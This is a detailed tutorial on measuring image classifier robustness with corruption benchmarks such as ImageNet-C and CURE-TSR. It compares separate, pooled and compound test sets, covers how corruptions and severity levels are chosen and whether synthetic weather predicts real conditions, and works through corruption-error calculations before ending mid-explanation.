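# Evaluating image classifier robustness with per-corruption and mixed-corruption test sets

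## What separate and mixed corruption test sets measure

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bus" or "Persian cat". The usual measure of its quality is accuracy, the fraction of test images it labels correctly. Most accuracy figures come from clear, well-lit photographs, and a classifier that does well on those can do much worse in fog, in poor light or with a noisy sensor. Corruption test sets measure that loss. A tester degrades labeled photographs in a controlled way and compares the classifier's accuracy on the degraded copies with its accuracy on the originals.

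A corruption is a change to an image, such as fog, darkening or noise, that lowers its quality but leaves the correct label unchanged. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) traces such changes to sensor errors and extreme imaging conditions. Severity is the strength of a corruption, usually a level from 1 to 5, with 0 meaning no corruption. Clean accuracy is the share of uncorrupted test images that the classifier labels correctly.

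*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a range of corruptions, each weighted by how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is the classifier's worst-case accuracy under small changes tailored to it.

### ImageNet-C and the separate set

The best-known corruption benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They wrote algorithms for 15 corruptions in four families:

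| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (typical of low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels, as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied each corruption at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. Each copy holds 50,000 images (*Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, 2026), so the benchmark has 3.75 million in total. Where they could, they also varied a corruption between images at the same severity, so that, for example, no two photographs have the same fog cloud.

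Each of the 75 copies is a separate set, meaning a test set in which every image has the same single corruption. ImageNet-C departs slightly from this definition because its files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a trace of compression, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out. A full run yields 75 accuracies for one classifier, which can show, for example, that it stays accurate under brightness changes at every level but fails under shot noise from level 3 upwards. Hendrycks and Dietterich condense the 75 figures into error scores relative to AlexNet, an older network.

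Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use ImageNet-C only for testing, because a classifier trained on its 15 corruptions would look more robust than it is, and to say so plainly if they do train on them. For tuning, they supply one extra corruption per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. Later papers sometimes add these four to the main 15, so some describe ImageNet-C as having 19 corruptions. The project's README, in a copy held by the software index Ecosyste.ms, also recommends testing on the distributed files instead of generating the corruptions afresh, so that every laboratory uses identical images. It advises readers to look up each method's results on all 15 corruptions, since some methods help on some corruptions and hurt on others, which is the main argument for keeping the sets separate.

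ImageNet-C gave the separate-set design its standard form, but the idea is a little older. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four networks of the time on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten from each class. They applied blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression separately, each at graded levels. The networks were sensitive to blur and noise but performed well under compression and reduced contrast. For example, one network correctly labelled a photograph of a Persian cat even after JPEG compression or a loss of contrast, but labelled it "toy poodle" after a little blur and "chow-chow" after a little noise. *CURE-TSR* (2017) also used a graded design before ImageNet-C, testing traffic-sign recognition at five levels for each category of difficult condition.

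*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) uses the benchmark's distributed files for motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog, and adds six sensor and transmission faults that the benchmark lacks.

ImageNet-C tests snow, blur and pixelation, but it does not deliberately combine corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless open their paper by observing that people are not confused by any of these three or by "novel combinations of these".

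### One photograph in three designs

Suppose that a tester has a photograph of a bus, along with a few thousand others, and is interested in fog and noise.

With separate sets, the bus appears twice, once in a set where every picture has fog but no sensor noise, and once in a set where every picture has sensor noise but no fog. The tester reports a separate accuracy for each set.

A pooled set is a mixed test set in which each image has one corruption, but the type of corruption varies between images. For example, one image might show a bus in fog, and the next a dog in a grainy photo. The tester reports one accuracy for the whole set.

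A compound set is a mixed test set in which each image has two or more corruptions at once. For example, the bus and dog images each have both fog and grain. This set also gives a single accuracy, but that accuracy measures performance on combined corruptions, which the other two designs don't include.

Published work uses "mixed" and "mixture" for both pooled and compound sets. In *No Frames, Just Frequencies*, a study of classifiers for smart glasses, Corti, Becker and Saukh (2026) evaluate on 63 "mixtures" of ImageNet-C corruptions in the compound sense. In their example, a single image gets a brightness change, then shot noise, then a contrast change, each at severity 2. *MixTTA* (2026) uses "mixed shifts" in the pooled sense, reporting accuracy on batches that contain 15 corruption types but only one per image. It describes the types as "combined within a single batch", which could be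 mistaken for a description of a compound set. Wang and colleagues list a dataset called Continuously Changing Corruptions, which is compound because its images combine pairs of corruptions, though the name doesn't suggest this. The safest way to tell the two kinds of set apart is to check how many corruptions each image has.

### Two classifiers that only a compound set separates

The choice of design can decide whether a weakness shows up at all. Take two invented classifiers, A and B, and test both on the same photographs:

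| Test images | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 95% |
| Fog on every image (separate set) | 90% | 90% |
| Noise on every image (separate set) | 80% | 80% |
| Fog on half, noise on the other half (pooled set) | 85% | 85% |
| Fog and noise on every image (compound set) | 75% | 50% |

On the first four rows nobody could choose between them. On the last, B fails on twice as many images as A.

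Out of every 100 photographs, B mislabels 10 in fog and 20 under noise, so it labels at least 70 correctly in both conditions. Yet it labels only 50 correctly when fog and noise are combined. At least 20 photographs must therefore be ones that B labels correctly under each corruption alone but mislabels under both together. For A, which scores 75% on the combined corruptions, there may be none. B's result counts as an interaction if the measured effect of the combined corruptions differs from the effect predicted from each alone, which depends on the rule used for the prediction. Under any rule, a buyer who expects foggy nights would want to know about the photographs that B mislabels only when the corruptions are combined.

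In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) compared three methods of training networks on clean images and six single corruptions, including blur, impulse noise and a contrast change. They tested the networks on 160 sequences of two to six of those corruptions, using datasets of handwritten characters, everyday objects and faces. All three methods had near-ceiling accuracy on single corruptions. Their accuracy differed more on the combinations, where a modular network, with one component trained to undo each corruption, had the highest mean accuracy in almost every comparison.

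The networks had trained on every individual corruption in the test, which largely explains their near-ceiling scores. The comparison was also uneven, because the modular network works only if someone supplies the list of corruptions in each test set. The study is therefore weak evidence about which method to deploy, but better evidence for the narrower point that near-equal scores on separate sets can accompany clearly unequal scores on compound ones. Mason and colleagues note that most earlier work had tested only single corruptions, although rain, fog and bright sun can occur at the same time.

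### Why pooling adds no information about combinations

A pooled test set doesn't measure how corruptions combine for an ordinary classifier, which labels each image independently. The classifier's accuracy on the pooled set is the average of its accuracies on the separate corruption sets, weighted by the number of images in each.

Suppose that a pooled set has N images and that a share w₁ of them carries the first corruption, w₂ the second, and so on up to wₖ. Write a₁, a₂, …, aₖ for the classifier's accuracies on the matching separate sets. Among the N × w₁ images with the first corruption, the classifier gets N × w₁ × a₁ right, and likewise for the others. Adding these up and dividing by N gives

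pooled accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ.

This is a weighted average of the separate accuracies. For A and B it is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%. No term in the sum refers to an image with two corruptions, so no choice of weights could bring out the difference between the two. (If the pooled set is a random sample of the images in the separate sets, the equation holds up to sampling error.)

The argument assumes that the classifier is fixed and that it classifies each image on its own. The foggy bus then gets the same label whether the next picture is foggy, grainy or clean. A classifier that updates itself from the incoming images is not fixed, so the mix of images in the test set can change its score.

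Pooling also loses information. A third classifier with 75% accuracy in fog and 95% under noise would score 85% on the same pooled set as A and B, though it has the opposite weakness. Readers can use the separate accuracies to calculate a pooled figure with any weights, but they cannot recover the separate accuracies from the pooled figure alone.

### What a pooled set is still good for

Sometimes a tester wants a single average. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by real-world frequency, and a pooled set with the same proportions estimates it directly. If four in five of a camera's degraded pictures are noisy and one in five is foggy, then A and B would each score 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 90% = 82%. Researchers rarely have such frequencies and tend to weight everything equally. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024),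 for example, reports the plain mean accuracy over all 19 corruptions and their severities, which is what an evenly pooled set would give.

The weighted figure is reliable only if conditions occur one at a time. If 40% of the camera's degraded pictures have fog only, 40% have noise only and 20% have both, A would score 83% in use and B 78%. No pooled set of single corruptions would predict that gap.

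The other advantage of a mixed test set is that it requires less computation. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 classifiers on ImageNet-C. Although the title refers to adversarial robustness, these corruptions are ordinary ones, not tailored to any classifier. Applying all 19 corruptions to 50,000 images produces 950,000 images at each severity. To keep the computation feasible, they instead drew 100,000 images at random from across the 19 corruptions at each severity. Over 36 classifiers and five severities, this reduced the number of classifications from 171 million to 18 million.

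Leaving out the other 153 million images loses little precision. With 100,000 images and an accuracy near 85%, random sampling error is roughly 0.2 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. However, the mixed set loses information about which corruptions cause the errors. In their detailed comparison of four networks, Zimmerli and colleagues give one figure per severity and none per corruption. For the most robust of the four, the share of initially correct answers that turned wrong rose from 5.4% at severity 1 to 29.6% at severity 5. These figures show that stronger corruption does more harm, but not whether fog, noise or blur was responsible.

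A tester can avoid that loss by recording which corruption each image carries, then splitting the pooled results into a small set for each corruption without running the classifier again. An even draw of 100,000 images contains about 5,300 for each of the 19 corruptions, enough to estimate accuracy on each one to within about one percentage point.

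## Choosing corruptions, severities and image sources

A corruption belongs in a test if the classifier is likely to encounter it in use. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are general-purpose, and few applications need exactly that set. For example, a traffic-sign classifier in a car has to handle images from a steamed-up lens, which ImageNet-C leaves out, but it will rarely receive images taken through frosted glass, which ImageNet-C includes.

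### From conditions of use to a list of corruptions

Traffic signs make a good worked example because researchers have published most of the steps. In *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software*, Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández (2019) trace poor images to seven problems with the surroundings (rain, darkness and backlight), the sign (dirt) or the camera (dirt or steam on the lens, and motion blur). For each problem, they work out how it looks in an image and what controls its strength. Rain, for example, appears as streaks. Heavier rain produces more streaks and makes them longer and thicker, while the wind and the car's direction determine their slant. Their three sample images show rain at 11.1, 21.6 and 33.3 mm per hour. Physical units are useful because a tester can look up how often each rate of rainfall occurs.

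*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) bases its corruptions on the conditions a roadworthy passenger car would meet in Germany. The researchers used nine corruptions, including haze and separate types for natural and artificial backlight. They generated 2.7 million realistic situations from German weather records and OpenStreetMap street locations, then drew from these at random to corrupt their test images. One situation can involve several corruptions, so the test set includes mixed-corruption images in roughly the proportions a driver would meet. Random draws like these estimate the error rate in use, but measuring the effect of each corruption also requires test sets with fixed corruptions at fixed severities.

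*CURE-TSR* has more than 2.2 million images of 14 types of traffic sign, cropped from street scenes, some filmed in Belgium and others simulated in the game engine Unreal Engine 4. Video-effects software added 12 conditions to the filmed scenes, each at five levels. The conditions are rain, snow, haze, shadow, darkening, overexposure, lens blur, Gaussian blur, dirty lens, noise, loss of colour and codec errors (faults in video compression). The simulated scenes have all of these except haze. The main test used 3,334 real-world images per condition and level, or 200,040 in all.

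*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) describes how the conditions were chosen for the parent video dataset. The researchers first proposed blur, exposure, rain and snow for a competition, and committee members recommended the rest. The researchers then looked through existing traffic datasets and found every condition except snow in real images. This check takes little effort, and any tester can repeat it with a sample of pictures from the intended camera. The paper also advises users to select only the conditions relevant to their application.

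A condition on the list may still fail to test what its name suggests. In *CURE-TSR*, even severe darkening reduced the classifiers' accuracy by only a few percent, because their preprocessing normalised the images. Higher levels of dirt on the lens did not always reduce accuracy more, because the software spread the dirt over the whole scene and some of it missed the sign. Codec errors cut accuracy by at least 30% at level 1, but they can shift a sign partly or wholly out of its crop. An image without its sign no longer matches its label, so the most severe cases are not corruptions in the sense used here. Human checks on the labels would catch these cases.

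### What a severity level means

The five severity levels in the CURE datasets are defined by their effect on visibility. According to *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, level 1 has no perceptible effect on the visibility of signs, level 3 makes small and distant ones difficult to see, and level 5 makes them nearly impossible to see. The researchers adjusted the software settings by eye to match these definitions. For darkening, they changed the exposure setting in equal steps from −1 to −9. For noise, they used settings of 20, 40, 60, 70 and 71, so the last step is much smaller than the first. A small drop in accuracy between noise levels 4 and 5 is therefore weak evidence of robustness to stronger noise.

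Level numbers are also hard to compare across corruptions. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) note that a "3" can stand for very different strengths even within one benchmark. Two software packages may both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 but blur the same photograph by different amounts. The researchers keep the original levels but measure how much each one changes the images, using three measures averaged over all images: PSNR (which compares pixels), SSIM (local structure) and LPIPS (features extracted by a neural network). For ImageNet-C, they found uneven gaps between levels and some corruptions whose measured strength did not rise steadily with the level.

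These measurements describe the change to the image, and Becker and colleagues warn against reading them as measures of difficulty for a classifier. They are still worth publishing beside the accuracies, because a reader who sees that fog at level 3 lowered accuracy more than noise at level 3 can then check whether the fog images were more distorted.

Another option is to tie severity levels to real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, compares synthetic rain and snow with labelled photographs of real weather. For each condition, the researchers chose two appearance statistics that distinguish bad weather from clear. They required every synthetic level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images on the matching statistic. This rules out unrealistically heavy snow, but the researchers note that it does not establish whether results carry over to real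 weather.

Testing only one severity level is risky because the better classifier at a mild level may be the worse one at a severe level. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports such changes of rank both on its own benchmark and with ImageNet-C's contrast corruption applied at seven levels, and notes that a single average hides them. A sensible range runs from a level that barely affects accuracy to the most severe level the application should handle.

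### Corruptions that test the same weakness

A list of corruptions based on conditions of use can contain near-duplicates. If robustness to one kind of noise always brings robustness to another, including both counts the same ability twice in the average. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) proposes a measure of this overlap based on whether training on one corruption helps with the other.

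To compare corruptions 1 and 2, they train three copies of the same network. The standard copy s sees only clean images. Copy m₁ also trains on images with corruption 1, and copy m₂ on images with corruption 2. They then test all three on clean images and on both corruptions. Let R₁(m) be model m's accuracy under corruption 1 divided by its clean accuracy, and define R₂(m) in the same way for corruption 2. The overlapping score is

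O = max{0, ½ × [(R₂(m₁) − R₂(s)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(s)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(s)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(s))]}.

The first fraction compares the gain under corruption 2 from training on corruption 1 with the gain from training on corruption 2 itself. The second fraction swaps the two corruptions. Identical corruptions score 1, and corruptions score 0 if training on one gives no gain under the other, in either direction.

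Here is an example with invented numbers. The standard copy keeps 50% of its clean accuracy under noise and 60% under blur. The noise-trained copy keeps 90% under noise and 75% under blur, while the blur-trained copy keeps 60% under noise and 90% under blur. Training on noise therefore raises the share kept under blur by 15 points, half of the 30 points gained by training on blur itself. Training on blur raises the share kept under noise by 10 points, a quarter of the 40 gained by training on noise. The score is the mean of 0.5 and 0.25, or 0.375.

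Scoring the overlap between every pair of corruptions requires only one model per corruption and one standard model. Laugros and colleagues did this for the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with two network designs, using a tenth of the ImageNet classes. It took about 30 models and two weeks on one graphics processor. Both designs gave very similar scores. The noises overlapped strongly with one another. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped significantly.

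This suggests that an average over ImageNet-C gives more weight to robustness to texture damage than to, say, brightness changes. To check this, Laugros and colleagues divided the benchmark into the eight corruptions that overlapped most (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They compared a standard ResNet-50, a widely used network, with four models known for good ImageNet-C results. The table shows how much each model reduced error relative to the standard network, in points on a scale where AlexNet's error is 100. Negative numbers mean the model did worse.

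| Training method | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized images | 10 | 5 | −3 | −6 |
| AugMix (blends of simple image edits) | 15 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| ANT (learned noise) | 21 | 5 | −5 | −8 |
| DeepAugment (distortions made inside a network) | 22 | 10 | −7 | −9 |

All four models gained more on the overlapping group. The standard network had more room for improvement there, with a score of 81 against 73 on the rest, but this doesn't explain gains that were roughly two to four times as large. Laugros and colleagues attribute the pattern to the imbalance of ImageNet-C, which researchers had used as a benchmark while developing three of the methods. This is plausible but hard to prove from four models. ANT, for instance, trains on noise, so it would probably do best on noise whatever benchmark its developers had used.

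The last two columns are more worrying because three of the four "robust" models did worse than the standard network on both corruptions. Border replaces a strip 10 to 45 pixels wide around the image's edge with a single random value, and obstruction does the same to a square with sides of 50 to 120 pixels. Neither overlapped with any ImageNet-C corruption. Something stuck to a camera's lens could produce either fault, and a good ImageNet-C score is no evidence that a model would handle it.

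Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already there. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to produce a single average. For diagnosis, *CrowdCC* gives good reasons to keep related corruptions. Its crowd-counting models ranked almost identically under lens flare and haze (a correlation of 0.944), yet the two corruptions arise at different stages of taking a picture and need different remedies. A tester can keep both and report them separately, but give them less weight in the average. Overlap is also an unsafe guide to which corruptions to combine. The overlap score measures whether training on one corruption helps with the other, and two corruptions with a score of 0 may still interact when applied to the same image.

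### Training images that resemble the test

Developers often train classifiers on altered images, which is called data augmentation. Most who report ImageNet-C results exclude its exact corruptions from this training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is too weak. They trained small classifiers on different augmentations, none of which was motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Training with shifted, sheared or rotated copies helped considerably, because several shifted copies of a picture look much like blur when overlaid. Changing colours did not help.

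To measure such resemblance, they needed a distance between image changes. They take a trained network and read off its last hidden layer, which describes an image as a list of numbers. For a given change t, they average the difference that it makes to this list over a sample of images x:

f(t) = average of [features of t(x) − features of x].

Two changes are similar if their f values are close. But a training scheme produces many different changes, and a corruption also varies between images. Mintun and colleagues therefore average f over random versions of the test corruption, then measure the distance from this average to the nearest of 100,000 changes sampled from the training scheme. They call this distance the minimal sample distance.

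They use the nearest change because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture. A distance between averages would have risen steadily as the share of impulse noise fell, so it would not have matched this pattern.

They compared this distance with test error for 512 augmentation schemes on CIFAR-10-C, a version of ImageNet-C with small images. On 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so error tended to be lower when the training images were closer. Brightness was an exception, and they suspect this is because their network features describe brightness changes poorly.

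Mintun and colleagues then built a test set on which resemblance would help less. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions, noises and obscuring effects. From these they assembled many candidate sets, keeping the average error of an ordinarily trained network close to its ImageNet-C error, and selected the ten corruptions furthest on average from ImageNet-C. This choice did not depend on how any of the augmentation methods performed. The resulting set, usually called ImageNet-C-bar after the bar over the C in its symbol, includes checkerboards, sparkles and several unusual noises.

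| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Stylized images | 52.4% | 55.8% | +3.4 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | +4.4 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | +5.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 |

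AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, do equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new set, AugMix still beats ordinary training by 5.3 points, but Patch Gaussian does so by only 1.1. The new set is not simply harder, since five other networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error. However, the figures depend on which corruptions are in the set. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would do about as well as ordinary training. Cameras rarely produce corruptions such as checkerboards, so the set is better for detecting gains that don't carry over to other corruptions than for predicting accuracy in use.

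Given these findings, a published evaluation should list every augmentation used in training, with its settings, and identify the test corruptions that each one resembles, as well as any it duplicates. It should also include results on some corruptions unlike anything in training. The four spare corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are a poor choice for this because, as Mintun and colleagues note, they are too similar to the main 15.

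The training images can matter a great deal. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained a small network in several ways and tested it on the heaviest rain in CURE-TSR. Accuracy was 57.9% with plain training, 29.7% with a version of AugMix, and 70.2%, the best result, with rain images produced by a generative model. Readers need these training details to see that 70.2% is not an estimate of accuracy in unfamiliar weather, because that network was trained on imitations of the test condition.

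### Overlays, depth-aware rendering and photographs

The simplest synthetic corruptions ignore the depth of the scene. This makes them fast, repeatable and easy to apply to any labelled photograph, but it also causes physical errors. For example, real fog hides a distant lorry more than a nearby sign, whereas a flat fog overlay doesn't vary with distance.

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the distance to each point in the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical formula:

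I(x) = R(x) × t(x) + A × (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β × d(x)).

Here R(x) is the clean image at pixel x, I(x) is the foggy image, and A is the light scattered by the fog. The share of light that gets through, t(x), falls as the distance d(x) or the fog's thickness β increases. With β at 0.05 per metre, 61% of the light from a sign 10 metres away gets through, compared with 5% from a sign 60 metres away.

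"3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" presents 20 corruptions, including blur that depends on distance, new light sources that cast shadows, and video compression. Fourteen leave the scene unchanged, while the other six change the viewpoint, how much of an object is visible, or how large it appears. For corruptions with a direct counterpart in ImageNet-C, such as motion blur, the paper matches ImageNet-C's average SSIM at each severity level so that results can be compared.

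Most photographs come without depth information, so Kar and colleagues used a neural network to estimate depth for ImageNet. On indoor scenes with known depth, errors on images made with estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with errors on images made with true depth. They also compared their focus effects with 200 images from professional effects software and found a correlation of 0.80. Both checks used a model that predicts surface orientation. The second compares one synthetic method with another, and neither check shows that the images match real photographs.

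Classifier results on the 3D version of ImageNet followed the same broad trends as those on ImageNet-C. But ANT lost its lead over AugMix, and adding AugMix to DeepAugment helped less than it had there. Some effects, such as new light sources, need a full 3D model of the scene, which ordinary photographs lack. The depth-aware version is probably worth the extra work for testers mainly concerned with fog or focus at varying distances, but scene depth makes no difference to sensor noise.

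Image generators can now add weather too, and the results can look convincing. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a jury of vision-language models accepted 93.3% of rain images edited by the Qwen model, the same share as for real rain photographs. But a generator may alter details that an overlay would leave alone, so the labels on its images need closer checks.

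Photographs of real conditions avoid these doubts about realism but give the tester less control, because the tester cannot get the same street at a chosen level of fog. According to *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019), the bad conditions in existing traffic datasets are usually mild, often nobody has recorded their type or level, and controlled experiments are impossible.

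### Do synthetic scores predict accuracy on real images?

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes in the test data carried over weakly or not at all to natural ones. They call a change synthetic if someone modified existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. Because better classifiers tend to do better everywhere, they counted a model as robust only if it beat the accuracy expected from its score on ordinary test images. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped with natural changes, but it did not always work.

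The natural test sets in that study included newly collected ImageNet-style images, objects in unusual settings, video frames and pictures chosen because a classifier had failed on them. The results are good evidence that a high corruption score does not mean general robustness. But none of the sets was a collection of bad-weather photographs, so the results don't show whether accuracy on synthetic fog predicts accuracy in real fog.

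A better choice of corruptions may somewhat improve predictions of robustness to natural distribution shifts. In a second paper, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) computed overlapping scores for 40 corruptions and sorted them into six categories. Five had a recognisable theme: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. They then generated thousands of small benchmarks from these categories and compared 21 models' accuracy losses on each benchmark with their losses on five natural test sets.

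The average correlation was 0.668 with six corruptions from two categories, 0.716 with six corruptions from all six categories, and 0.748 with three corruptions from each of the six. Among 12-corruption benchmarks covering every category, it fell from 0.740 for the most balanced to 0.680 for the least balanced. The existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, reached 0.702 at best. But both did better than the new selections on the fresh ImageNet-style collection, and the 0.046 gap between 0.702 and 0.748 is small for a sample of 21 models. Covering several categories evenly is sensible anyway and takes little extra work. The natural sets included sketches and artworks, so this study doesn't settle the question about weather either.

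More direct evidence on weather comes from semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) added the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3 to street scenes. They compared models' scores on these images with their scores on real street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night.

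| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, which seems too optimistic. They did not adjust for performance on clean images, so part of the 0.759 may only reflect that some models are generally more accurate. The rows for single conditions also differ widely. Synthetic frost predicted results in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption named after a real condition is not necessarily the best predictor of it. The weak result for night is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter.

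Lighting was also a problem in *Failure or Drift?* (2026), which compares programs that track a moving camera's position from its video. In synthetic rain with altered contrast, DROID-SLAM's average error was 17.96 metres lower than DPVO's, and in real rain it was 16.40 metres lower. DROID-SLAM also did better in synthetic fog and on a real winter drive. But in evening light, DROID-SLAM's error was 5.51 metres lower on the synthetic images, while DPVO's was 10.85 metres lower on the real drive. Two ways of simulating low light had agreed perfectly on how DPVO's performance would change with severity, so agreement between simulations can't replace testing on real images. The paper suggests that the simulations missed several factors, including headlights, automatic exposure, uneven light and the route itself.

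Both studies concern tasks other than classification, and the second has only one real drive per condition. Together they suggest that synthetic snow and rain are more trustworthy than synthetic fog or darkness, at least for comparing models. Neither supports treating accuracy on synthetic images as an estimate of accuracy on the road. It is therefore worth checking results against a modest set of real photographs for each important condition, especially those involving light.

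### Why photographs taken in fog differ in more than fog

Mintun and colleagues point out that datasets of real corrupted images mix changes in image quality with changes in content. Fog is more common in some places, seasons and hours than in others, so a set of foggy photographs may show more valleys and early mornings than a clear set, with different traffic and lower light. Drivers also turn on their headlights in fog, and the camera adjusts its exposure.

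Such differences can lower accuracy even if the fog itself has no effect on the classifier. Suppose that a classifier labels 95% of speed-limit signs and 75% of cycling signs correctly in any weather. If the clear photographs contain 80% speed-limit signs and 20% cycling signs, its accuracy on them is 91%. If the foggy photographs come from country lanes and contain equal numbers of each sign, its accuracy on them is 85%. A tester who compared only the overall accuracies would wrongly attribute the six-point drop to the fog.

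The same mismatch affects comparisons between real and synthetic weather. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* also measured the distance between edited images and real bad-weather photographs in a network's feature space. The paper argues that some gap is unavoidable because the edited images began as clear-day scenes with a different underlying structure. So if a classifier does worse in real fog than in synthetic fog, the simulation may be too mild, or the real foggy scenes may be harder for other reasons.

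The best remedy is to photograph the same scene with and without the condition. *WeatherBench* (2025) has such aligned pairs for real rain, snow and haze, though its purpose is to train programs that remove weather from images. For lighting, some researchers have photographed the same objects with each camera setting under each lighting condition. Where pairs are unavailable, a tester can record the place, time and contents of each photograph and compare photographs that are similar in these respects. In the example above, comparing only speed-limit signs gives 95% in both sets and removes the false effect. This matching cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded.

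## Scoring a classifier on each corruption separately

Synthetic corruptions make fair comparison easy, because a tester can score exactly the same photographs with and without each one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier. Its weights, its preprocessing and any statistics it uses to normalise images must stay fixed throughout the test.
2. Classify the clean images and calculate clean accuracy.
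3. Classify the same images under each corruption at each severity. Generate and save the corrupted files beforehand, so that every classifier receives identical noise and fog.
4. For every image, record the photograph, corruption, severity, correct label, predicted label and confidence (the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen label).

A full ImageNet-C run produces about 3.8 million of these records, which fit in a file of manageable size. Unlike saved accuracies alone, they let the tester check later whether two classifiers fail on the same photographs, or whether a classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

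### Calculating the scores by hand

In this example, the fog and noise test sets for classifier A, the hypothetical classifier with 95% clean accuracy, each have five severity levels. The table compares classifier A's accuracies with those of an older reference network.

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fog | 95% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 88% | 84% | 90% |
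| A, noise | 95% | 93% | 90% | 84% | 73% | 60% | 80% |
| Reference, fog | 80% | 76% | 72% | 66% | 58% | 48% | 64% |
| Reference, noise | 80% | 72% | 62% | 48% | 36% | 22% | 48% |

The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus mean accuracy under the corruption. Classifier A loses 5 points in fog and 15 under noise. The retained share is mean accuracy under the corruption divided by clean accuracy, which gives 94.7% in fog and 84.2% under noise.

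The drop in percentage points and the share of accuracy retained can rank classifiers differently. A classifier that falls from 95% to 76% loses 19 points and retains 80% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 60% to 45% loses 15 points but retains 75%. Readers can calculate either measure from the other if clean accuracy is also reported.

Corruption error (CE) is the score that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced for ImageNet-C. Write E(s, c) for the share of images that the classifier gets wrong at severity s of corruption c, and R(s, c) for the reference network's share. Then

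CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [R(1, c) + … + R(5, c)].

On fog, A's errors add up to 50 (6 + 7 + 9 + 12 + 16) and the reference network's add up to 180 (24 + 28 + 34 + 42 + 52), so A's corruption error (CE) is 50/180, or 27.8%. On noise, A's CE is 100/260, or 38.5%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the CEs, which is 33.1% here.

Relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error first, so it compares how much each one deteriorates:

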